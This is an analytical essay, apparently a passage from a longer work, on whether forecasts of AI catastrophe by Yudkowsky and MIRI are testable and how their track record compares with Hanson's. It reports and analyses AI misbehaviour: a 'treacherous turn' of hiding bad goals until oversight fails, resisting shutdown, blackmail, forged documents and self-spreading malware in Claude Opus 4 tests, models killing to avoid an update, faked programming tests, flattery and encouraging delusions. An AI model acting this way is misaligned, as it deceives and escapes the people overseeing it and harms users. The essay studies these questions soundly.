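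The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disagrees, arguing that there will be "canaries", achievements that would warn people human-level AI was coming. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant replied that canaries are useful only if they come well before AGI.

The fire-alarm argument does not excuse pessimists from making predictions. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be warning signs, and someone who expects people to argue about those signs can still describe them beforehand. He also made a demand much like Barnett's. At a conference where a panel of eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two tentatively offered answers, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher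 without breaking them. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can use a model to predict what will be impossible in ten years should also be able to use it to make weaker predictions about the next two.

Yudkowsky can point to a difference between the cases. A model that rules out AGI for ten years also rules it out for two, and should rule out some lesser feats as well. A claim about what a superintelligence would do doesn't directly imply anything about the next two years. But Yudkowsky also complained that the panel had no worked-out model behind its confidence, and Barnett makes the same complaint about MIRI's confidence.

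### What supports a forecast of the end

Barnett's opponents offered examples from science in which the end is easier to predict than the middle. A chemist can often predict which substances a reaction will leave behind while knowing little about the unstable ones that form on the way. At constant temperature and pressure, a mixture changes in whatever direction lowers its free energy, and chemists have measured the free energies of thousands of substances. They can't tell from free energies alone how long the change will take. Diamond should turn into graphite at room temperature, for example, but too slowly for anyone to observe. Barnett accepted the example from chemistry because chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable reason to think that AI development will end in one particular state however people go about it, let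 alone one in which everyone is dead.

Another example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is (1/2)^t. After an hour this is (1/2)^60, or about 1 in 1.15 billion billion, although nobody can say in which minute the atom will decay. The formula also gives the chance at every earlier moment, such as 50% after one minute, 3% after five and 0.1% after ten. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched great numbers of identical atoms, and the theory is easy to test the same way. With a thousand such atoms, about 500 should be left after the first minute, and if 900 were left, the physicist would have the wrong half-life. We have no such sample for AI. In the fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if we had seen a thousand Earths we might know whether a computer that wins at the board game Go reliably precedes AGI by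 ten years, but we have seen only one.

A third comparison was with climate. Scientists can say something about the climate of 2100 even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead, because a long-run average depends on how much heat the planet retains, not on the path of each storm. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single value, and that the proper comparison is between the climate of 2100 and the climate of 2040, which is normally easier to predict.

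An opponent found an exception in which the later state is more predictable than the earlier one. If the Gulf Stream will collapse sometime before 2095, most likely around 2050, we can be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100 but only about 60% sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. Even so, anyone who makes this forecast has also given a probability for 2040 and has had to assume something about greenhouse-gas emissions in every decade before 2100.

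Leonardo da Vinci and the Wright brothers are a different kind of example, because they saw that birds fly and inferred that people could too. The inference needed no knowledge of engineering, and it held even though early designs with flapping wings failed. Defenders of MIRI similarly argue that brains prove intelligence is physically possible, and that nothing suggests humans have reached its limit. The example supports the first premise of the argument for doom, that human ability is not the upper limit. But birds showed only that flight was possible, and Barnett objected to MIRI's confidence that superintelligence will lead to doom, not to the claim that it is possible and could be dangerous.

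### What a true theory should predict on the way

The best counterexamples came from a participant who thought that someone who can predict later events can usually predict something about earlier ones. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear beforehand, even if she can't say what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for infections in the second month, though they could not have said how hard it would be to make a vaccine.

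Suppose an epidemic starts with 1,000 cases and a forecaster expects the number to double every ten days, reaching 64,000 after 60 days and about 33 million after 150. If there are only 5,000 cases on day 60, the forecaster has overestimated the rate of growth, and at the slower rate there will be about 56,000 cases on day 150. People can use the day-60 count to check the day-150 forecast while there is still time to act.

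The participant concluded from these cases that a true theory about later events need not predict everything that happens earlier, but should usually make some prediction that other theories do not. He left open whether MIRI's theory had done so.

A prediction has to be specific to a view to count as evidence for it. Another participant, who shared some of MIRI's worries, predicted that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs would probably arrive before a deadly one. He doubted that being right would make anyone take his fears more seriously, and with reason, since many optimists expect the same thing. Kokotajlo had this difficulty in mind when he called falsifiability relative, and Yudkowsky met it in 2021 when he looked for bets with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

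The principle also allows exceptions. The signs that a theory predicts may appear too late to be useful, or the process may have no visible early stage. Someone who claims such an exception still needs other evidence for the predicted outcome, just as the physicist has evidence from other atoms.

### Whether the future resembles a chess match

There is plenty of evidence of this kind that Stockfish would win. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, has had a rating of 2853, against an estimated 3549 for Stockfish 14. With a draw counted as half a point, his expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(696/400)), or about 1.8% of the points. The estimate is rough because people and programs seldom play each other in serious games. Barnett accepts that Stockfish would win, but he thinks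 the analogy seems persuasive only because it leaves out what the corresponding game with an AI would be.

He asked first why we should expect a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses. Economists have long known that a weaker party can have something to offer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that people and AIs will be able to trade to mutual benefit for longer than is usually assumed, because trade depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose that in an hour an AI could design 1,000 machines or repair 100, while a person could design one or repair ten. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. Both gain if the AI gives the person one design for each repair.

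The pessimist's best answer is that this makes trade better for the AI than leaving people alone, but not necessarily better than taking the land and energy they live on. People usually settle their disputes without war, partly because war is expensive. An AI that could win with almost no losses or risk would have less reason to settle. The chess analogy cannot show whether any AI will have so large an advantage.

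Barnett also asked who the players are, since a chess match has two, while the real world has billions of people and may have many AIs with different goals. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts a future where one AI dominates and people own property only at its whim with a future where many AIs trade and compete. Millidge considers the second more likely because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is hard to scale up quickly and the leading developers are close together.

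The usual reply is that many AIs could still form one side. The blog Bayesian Investor summarises Yudkowsky's view that several powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate so well that they functioned as a single AI in their dealings with people. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous if there were enough of them, because they could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Such opponents are possible, but the conclusion then depends on a forecast that AIs will side with one another against people, and Stockfish's record is not evidence for that.

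Barnett then asked whether the AI would want to win at all. It might not be an agent, or it might not want this kind of outcome. This objection points to a tension in the pessimists' case. *Belief in Intelligence* says that Kasparov's victory is predictable because we know his goal, yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can know what goals a superintelligence will have.

They can answer that very different goals require some of the same means. A passenger who has no idea where the driver is going can still expect him to stop for petrol. An AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This is a better argument than the chess analogy, and people could look for both tendencies in AIs that are still too weak to win.

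Finally, Barnett asked what winning would mean, since an AI might win by becoming richer than humanity or by killing everyone. Kokotajlo, for example, agreed with a reader who summarised his view as an AI takeover that would probably leave humanity a very small fraction of the universe. That would still be an AI catastrophe, but it would not fit the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

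Chess players also start with equal forces, while humanity would start with the factories, the armies and the power supply. One forecaster guessed that an amateur rated about 1100 would have an even chance against Stockfish if Stockfish began without its queen and a rook, but only a 1% chance if it lacked just the queen. When he learned that the amateur had devised strategies for these games, he said he had made a big mistake by forgetting that a person can adapt. Stockfish had never trained on such positions. A superintelligence would presumably adapt too, so the episode offers little comfort, but it shows how much a forecast of the winner depends on the starting position.

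The real world is also less predictable than a chessboard. Some critics think wars and economies are too chaotic for anyone to steer, however clever. A reader of Understanding AI answered that unstable systems can be easier to control because small pushes have large effects. Someone balancing a broom on his palm relies on this, but has to watch the broom constantly and correct it in time. An AI trying to steer a society would need similarly good information.

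### Good behaviour before the critical point

Pessimists expect few warning signs from AI, partly because a sufficiently capable AI would understand that developers retrain or shut down systems that misbehave. If it had goals that its developers would reject, it would do best to behave well until they could no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the later switch to misbehavior a "treacherous turn".

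The argument explains why people might see nothing alarming before a catastrophe. It also makes good behaviour weak evidence of good goals, because an AI with bad goals would have reason to behave the same way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares undated warnings about AI to predicting that a man will die, a much less radical claim than naming the year. If a pessimist had predicted that AI would become dangerous once developers used a certain amount of computing power, and they passed that level safely, the prediction would have failed.

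Concealment, however, requires an AI to have fairly stable goals, recognise when people are testing it and avoid mistakes over a long period. Unless all these abilities arrive together, there should be a period when AIs with bad goals try clumsily to deceive people.

While AIs are still clumsy at hiding bad goals, a clean record should make such goals seem less likely, as in the example of the twelve clean months. Later, AIs may hide bad goals so well that researchers catch the bad ones no more often than they wrongly accuse the good ones. After that, further good behaviour should not change the estimate. The pessimists' argument is therefore strong for very capable AIs and much weaker for earlier ones.

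A pessimist can escape this conclusion by saying that dangerous goals and the skill to hide them will appear almost at once. Yudkowsky told his interviewer that an AI would probably have rewritten itself by the time everybody fell over dead, so its progress would no longer follow the earlier curve. Kokotajlo expects a less abrupt change, so his version of the theory could more easily be refuted in the meantime.

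Visible deception by AIs would not necessarily raise P(doom), even if it confirmed that they had bad goals. Yudkowsky said the most favourable surprises were ones in which AI systems became openly alarming and people responded with more sensible policies. In that case, a superintelligence would be more likely to cause a catastrophe if anyone built it, but governments might be more likely to prevent anyone from building one.

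Pessimists and optimists expect different behaviour from an AI that believes it can misbehave without being caught. If pessimists are right, AIs with long-term goals should behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and this difference should appear as they become able to plan. Optimists should expect little difference, or one that further training removes. Researchers could test this by giving AIs of increasing ability chances to misbehave seemingly without being caught, and separately checking whether each AI recognised the test. If the AIs behaved equally well at every level of ability, including levels at which they didn't recognise the test, that would count against the pessimists. If misbehaviour disappeared only when the AIs began to recognise the tests, that would support the pessimists.

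## The charge that the predictions made have failed

Barnett has accused MIRI both of making no testable predictions and of making one that failed. The two charges are consistent because they concern different claims, and evidence can undermine an argument for a belief without testing the belief itself. In 2023 he argued that the claim that it would be hard to specify what people value, one of the arguments for believing that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, now looked wrong. In 2024 he complained that the belief itself lacked testable predictions.

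A failed prediction should lower P(doom) directly if it was part of the case for catastrophe. If it was a side forecast, such as a date for some invention, its failure mainly gives people a reason to trust the forecaster less. Critics say Yudkowsky has made both kinds of mistake.

### Nanotechnology and the first plans for AGI

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay telling readers that the best they could now hope for was to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought the essay had a large effect because of who wrote it, since it contained no significant new arguments. His reply, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), gives six examples of what he considered overconfidence or a failure to admit it. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject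 for a long time. He also said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

The oldest example comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. He guessed that nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to arrive suddenly and to cause human extinction by default, because somebody would misuse it. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a major reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The institute originally planned to build a well-behaved superintelligence quickly enough to deal with the danger.

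By 2001 Yudkowsky apparently thought his own small team could do this. The institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, which its documentation described as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel saw little sign that any of this work had been useful to later AI research.

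Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he disowned these opinions long ago. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared citing the 1999 example to criticising somebody's old school essays. The same defender thought 2020 was a reasonable outer limit for someone writing in 2001, and noted that Yudkowsky went on in that passage to call his dates "only a guess" that depended on funding.

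Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky was not especially young at 20, and that his 1999 forecast closely resembles his present one. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause extinction. Another critic added that an opinion stays on a person's record even after they disown it.

The mistake is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment now if he learned from it. Garfinkel had looked for an explanation from Yudkowsky of what the nanotechnology forecast had taught him, but could not find one. A colleague from MIRI pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays about Yudkowsky's early errors. Garfinkel had read these as an account of why Yudkowsky was slow to worry about alignment, with little about forecasting. Another defender found a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky mentions a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a nanotechnology war before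 2015. Yudkowsky grants that readers might find this relevant, and says that being plainly wrong had helped the futurist notice his error.

Yudkowsky's predicted dates for nanotechnology were clearly wrong. The present argument for AI catastrophe does not depend on when nanotechnology arrives, so the error affects only how far to trust his confidence.

### A brain in a box in a basement

The disputed forecasts about how AI would develop bear more directly on the argument for doom. Most of them come from *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects blog posts, a live debate and later essays. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in ability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far cleverer than anything else. He pictured a small team with a few deep insights, working on what he called, in a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".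 The team would write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI would make the remaining improvements. Hanson expected many AIs and their owners to improve together, as firms in an economy do.

Garfinkel considers this forecast extreme and its justification weak. Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, and that a small change in architecture separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that a short genome might show that a mind needs no more than about 10 million lines of code, but would not show how much computing power running or training one takes.

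Garfinkel also writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But Hanson had raised that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that reaching a critical point would take some years of work and that an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (100-fold to a million-fold) would follow before nanotechnology arrived. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and argues that even a much smaller figure would be extreme.

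The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn carried out a more systematic audit in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). He searched the 700-page debate for disagreements on which strong evidence had since appeared, and for each one asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view would have made later events more surprising. Keeping to one text made it harder to pick only the good or bad predictions, and comparing two people gave him a baseline.

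| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was clearly right |
| Which would come first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky looks right, but both were very unsure |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No, even if they had the same design | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson was right |
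| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson was right |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson was right |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Little of it, with the right architecture | A great deal of it | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few large insights or many small ones? | A few large ones | Many small ones | Hanson, on the likelier reading |

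1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, though a reader who gave great weight to Cyc might call it a draw.

The disagreement about computing power matters most. In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Since 2012, most progress has come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used to train them doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, which makes 16 doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view in 2008 would not have expected this.

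Yudkowsky later replied that recent results needed so much computing power because of the researchers' limitations, not because computer science requires it. This may be true, and it would matter if a superintelligence could find the efficient methods that people had missed. But it replaces a forecast about what people would do with a claim about what is possible, which no amount of spending on computers could refute. Another defender said that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress, and that Yudkowsky never called computing power irrelevant. The second point is fair, since he allowed that a large agency might build an AI on enormous amounts of hardware, though he didn't expect it.

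Critics also say that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, and one accused him of mocking them. In his essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (November 2008), he made fun of how their supporters marketed them as a revolutionary idea. He said they had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but that he drew no particular conclusion from this. A defender can therefore say that he was criticising the marketing and never predicted that the technique would fail. Critics have a stronger case when they say that he did not foresee how important it would become. In the same year he argued that two AIs with the same design would form thoughts "effectively written in a different language". By 2023, as 1a3orn points out, most of the field had adopted one kind of network, and engineers could sometimes combine two trained versions of a model by averaging their weights.

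The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs to learn from human knowledge. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this supported his view. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought this favoured Hanson if language models turned out to be the more important route to general intelligence, but was unsure whether they would.

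Several of Yudkowsky's defenders reject the audit's overall conclusion. One still expects a sudden, local jump in ability, a forecast that remained open in 2023 because it concerns what happens once an AI can take over its own improvement. Readers of 1a3orn's post also questioned whether he had interpreted Hanson correctly. One reviewer concluded that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people are still arguing about how it turned out after its time has passed.

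If Yudkowsky was wrong about the small team, the path to superintelligence is easier to watch. Governments can find a building full of specialised chips more easily than a program on a desktop computer. AIs that improve gradually also give engineers more time to see and correct failures. Garfinkel thinks a sudden jump was the central premise of the older arguments for AI risk, because it was supposed to give one AI the chance to overpower everyone. He says many researchers have since become less convinced of it. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in those years, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments then available did not justify so high a figure.

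A defender answered that he knew of no writing that treated a sudden jump as necessary to the argument, and that it might not matter whether AI took a week or four years to go far beyond human intelligence. The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports him, since it requires only that somebody build a superintelligence. Still, four years would give people many more chances than a week to notice that something was wrong. Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump should lower the risk estimate of anyone who relied on it, but should make little difference to someone who thinks engineers could not fix the problem even with more time.

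### Whether machines would understand human values

The dispute about values began with Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device that grants wishes without understanding what the wisher intends. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the device throws her out. Yudkowsky's point was that people care about too many things for any short instruction to capture.

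Modern language models rarely misunderstand people badly, so some critics say that MIRI predicted AIs would not understand human values and that the prediction failed. MIRI's researchers answer that they never predicted this. They expected a superintelligence to understand what people want but not to care, and their writing supports them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda said that an AI clever enough to work out its makers' goals would still need a reason to pursue them. It gave the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not give up contraceptives.

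In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett accepts this defence and makes a different charge. He distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. He uses "specifying" to mean producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, and that people can inspect and use. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing.

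1. MIRI's researchers thought that specifying human values would be hard, and that getting an AI to pursue them would also be hard.
2. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, can tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, nearly as well as an average person.
3. Developers will soon be able to use a model of this kind as an adequate specification of human values.
4. Specifying human values is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, and they should think alignment somewhat easier than they did.

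Barnett supports the first premise mostly with statements from 2016 and 2017. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. He also treated choosing the right objective as a separate task from making the AI pursue it, and called both critical.

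Yudkowsky added a note to the parable in May 2024, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He said the parable was about how complex human values are, and therefore how much has to get into an AI's goals, and that it made no claim about what an AI could predict or understand. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise. He argued that if somebody has a reliable function for judging outcomes, the AI only needs to care about that function, which is simpler than getting it to care about everything people value.

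Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect such a function directly to an AI's goals, and that it has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button to reward the AI. An AI that wanted the reward could then drug the person or build a robot to press the button. Barnett was more hopeful, because he thinks that judging work is usually easier than producing it and that people can use simpler tools to help them supervise. They were now arguing about whether supervision would work, which MIRI's old statements could not settle.

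Another participant in the discussion asked how much the complexity of human values contributes to the case for doom. Suppose it takes N bits to specify a goal. If training produced goals of that length at random, the chance of getting the right one would be 1 in 2^N. For a fairly simple goal of 100 bits, this is about 1 in 10^30. That chance is already negligible, so a more complex goal would make little practical difference. But if developers can direct the process, complexity may not be much of an obstacle, because training already gets machines to compute very complicated functions. On either assumption, the main difficulty is getting the AI to act on the right function.

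A better reply to Barnett is that a specification good enough for a person may not be good enough for a superintelligence. Suppose a model rates almost every plan correctly, but one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that it rates as excellent. Someone who considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of meeting one of these mistakes. An AI that searches a million plans for the highest rating will meet about a hundred of them and may well choose one. Barnett anticipated the demand for a higher standard and called it unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's essays, which seemed to him to require only the judgments an ordinary person would make. He may be right about the essays, but that doesn't show that ordinary judgment would be safe.

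Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their models. In 2010, when someone remarked that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett suspects that specifying values looked so hard because AIs were expected to understand language late. If they learned to do so only just before they became dangerous, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make them safe.

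How much this should change a pessimist's mind depends on what he believed before. Suppose one pessimist gave a 50% chance that people would manage to specify human values, and a 20% chance that they could then make an AI pursue them. If the first problem turns out to be solved, his estimate of the chance of success doubles from 10% to 20%. Another pessimist, who gave the same 20% for the second problem but was already 99% sure that the first was solvable, goes from 19.8% to 20%. Soares has said that most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, which puts him closer to the second pessimist. The statements of 2016 and 2017 suggest that MIRI's public case was closer to the first.

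### Selective examples and general successes

Many readers objected to how Garfinkel chose his examples. Suppose a good forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 70% chance of coming true. The chance that at least two will fail is over 99%, so a critic looking for two failures will almost always find them. Garfinkel defended his selection by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes and that many people already had a very high opinion of him. He later conceded that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read old documents to learn the history of the field, come away with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected, and then used the cases that first came to mind.

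Garfinkel also became less confident in one of his examples, in which he accused Yudkowsky of overrating "coherence arguments". These arguments try to show that an AI that avoids self-defeating choices will act as if it were maximising some quantity. After readers offered a more favourable interpretation of what Yudkowsky had meant, Garfinkel said he might drop the example.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that anyone who explores a new subject will make some bad forecasts, and that people with cleaner records had often avoided saying anything bold. He would correct for the overconfidence and keep listening to the ideas. For example, he imagined an organisation whose value depends on a few key claims, to which Yudkowsky gives a 90% chance and everybody else 10%. Someone who halves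 Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, and gives it 30% of the weight, gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. This is about twice the figure they would get by ignoring Yudkowsky, and Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding what to fund.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic is useful in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it is useful in half of them. Other participants doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was so extreme, and Ngo guessed it was about 95%. At 95%, the work would still be useful in only a tenth as many futures as at 50%. Ngo's defence works better for deciding which ideas deserve attention than for deciding how to act on a probability.

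Yudkowsky's defenders also point to what he got right. He was among the first to argue that powerful AI was coming and would matter more than almost anything else, when few people took the idea seriously. He claims that his early judgments on this have held up better than those of most people who wanted to improve the world at the time. One reader, who also considered him overconfident, said that from about 2004 to 2014 he had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk, but later decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better.

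Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century. But Hanson thought so too, so the prediction's success is almost no reason to favour Yudkowsky over him. One critic suggested that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was a better guide on that question.

Vague predictions are also easy to claim as successes afterwards. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3, an earlier language model, supported his side of the debate with Hanson, because a simple design had turned out to work across many subjects. He recalled having argued that people have no special part of the brain for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for this argument and could not find it. He did find a claim that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that claim was not about whether its design would be simple.

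### Other people's forecasts

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made their predictions easier to check by publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this detailed scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one ending they then kill everyone. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025, they estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 put the figure at 75%. Something that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years and one month at 65% of the pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

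On this measure the scenario was too fast, but it described the direction of events well enough for its writers to estimate how far reality lagged behind it. Their estimate calls for some caution because they were grading their own work, but anyone can repeat the exercise because the scenario has dates. Kokotajlo could be wrong about the pace by a year or two and still be right about the danger, and the extra time might help people avoid it.

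Less alarmed forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts, and people with excellent forecasting records, about the future of AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Critics who hold early dates against Yudkowsky should therefore also count late dates against the experts. (Yudkowsky hasn't always been early either. According to his colleague at MIRI, he expected AI to take longer to master Go than at least one other researcher in the field did.)

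### What a record on capabilities says about extinction

Forecasts of benchmark scores and the pace of research test only one part of a P(doom), which is the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence by a given date. The pessimist put that chance at 50% by 2045 and the chance of catastrophe if it is built at 95%, so his P(doom) was about 48%. If he learns that he tends to expect things too early and lowers the 50% to 35%, his P(doom) falls to 33%. An expert who puts the same two chances at 30% and 3% has a P(doom) of 0.9%. If she learns that she tends to expect things too late and raises the 30% to 60%, her P(doom) rises to 1.8%. She then expects superintelligence sooner than he does, but his P(doom) is still about 18 times hers because they disagree mainly about what a superintelligence would do.

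A poor record of forecasting AI capabilities can still cast doubt on someone's view of what a superintelligence would do, by showing that their way of reasoning is unreliable. 1a3orn noticed that Yudkowsky had based his forecasts about computing power partly on human evolution and the size of human skulls, while Hanson had relied on economic ideas that had already made successful predictions elsewhere. MIRI's argument about AI's goals also draws on human evolution, as in the example of contraceptives. If one such inference fails, that is a reason to be less confident in the next, but it doesn't show that the next is false. Hanson's misplaced faith in Cyc also shows that a sensible general approach can still lead to a bad forecast.

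Differing definitions of doom also make it harder to compare forecasters' track records with their estimates of its probability. 1a3orn reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%, but readers of his post pointed out that the two men mean different things by the word. Hanson welcomes some futures that Yudkowsky might regard as catastrophes, such as one in which AIs replace people and settle the stars. Even if Hanson had predicted every step of AI's development correctly, his low figure would not mean that people are likely to survive.

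Of the disputed predictions, the one about human values comes closest to testing what a superintelligence would do, because it concerns what engineers can put into a machine. Barnett and his critics agree that GPT-4 can describe good behaviour, but disagree about whether AIs that can describe it will keep behaving well as they become more capable.

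## Whether the misbehavior of current AI systems counts as evidence

AI systems sometimes misbehave, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this supports their theory that training gives AIs goals nobody intended. How much it supports the theory depends partly on whether the theory predicted it. A theory predicts an observation if people can derive the observation before they know the result. If they already know the result and interpret or adjust the theory to fit, they are accommodating the observation instead.

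Under Bayes' rule, it makes no difference whether an observation came before or after the theory, because all that matters is how much more probable the observation is on one theory than on its rival. Astronomers had known about a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Physicists still counted the explanation in his favour, because the theory contained nothing he could have adjusted to get the right answer.

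Most theories don't imply a single outcome. Suppose a theory comes in ten equally plausible versions, each implying a different one of ten possible outcomes. Whatever happens, its supporters can point to a version that implied it. But the theory as a whole gave that outcome only a 10% chance, the same as a rival theory on which all ten outcomes were equally likely, so it gains no support over the rival. If its supporters had committed to the right version beforehand, the result would have multiplied the odds of that version relative to the rival by ten. People who explain events afterwards can also choose which events to explain, and anyone who searches a year of news for strange chatbot behaviour will find some, whatever its cause.

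### Six kinds of misbehaviour

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most people most of the time. They say an AI might behave this way because it deeply wants to help, or because it has "alien drives", strange motives that happen to produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions but not in others. To tell which, they look at six unusual cases.

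1. In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. The released version still resorted to blackmail occasionally, though Anthropic found this rare and hard to provoke.
2. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person to avoid an update.
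3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user said that it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again in less obvious places.
4. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

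Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases are just what the alien-drives theory predicts, and that they conflict with the AI companies' view that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and his co-founders reply that the behaviours are rare and that all six are distinctly human. Hitler was a person, and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so if they mainly imitate people, we should expect them to show some human vices.

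Nobody attached probabilities to these theories in advance, so comparing them requires some judgement.

| Observation | If AIs have alien drives | If AIs imitate people | If AIs are easily made helpful | Which theory gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, sabotage and killing in staged tests | Likely, if the AI has goals to protect | Likely, since people and fictional characters under threat do such things | Unlikely | Alien drives and imitation, about equally |
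| Cheating on programming tasks | Likely, if training rewards passing the tests | Fairly likely, since people cheat | Unlikely, especially after a correction | Alien drives, slightly |
| Grok's antisemitism | Some strange fault is likely, but not this one in particular | Fairly likely, given what people post online | Unlikely | Imitation |
| Flattery | Likely, if training rewards approval | Likely, since people flatter | Possible as a brief fault | Neither alien drives nor imitation |
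| Encouraging delusions | Likely | Less likely, since few people would do it | Unlikely | Alien drives |
| Helpfulness in most ordinary use | Likely, because developers train for it | Likely | Almost certain | Easily made helpful, slightly |

The six cases are mainly evidence against the idea that AIs are easy to make helpful in all circumstances. They are much weaker evidence that the motives behind the behaviour are alien rather than human.

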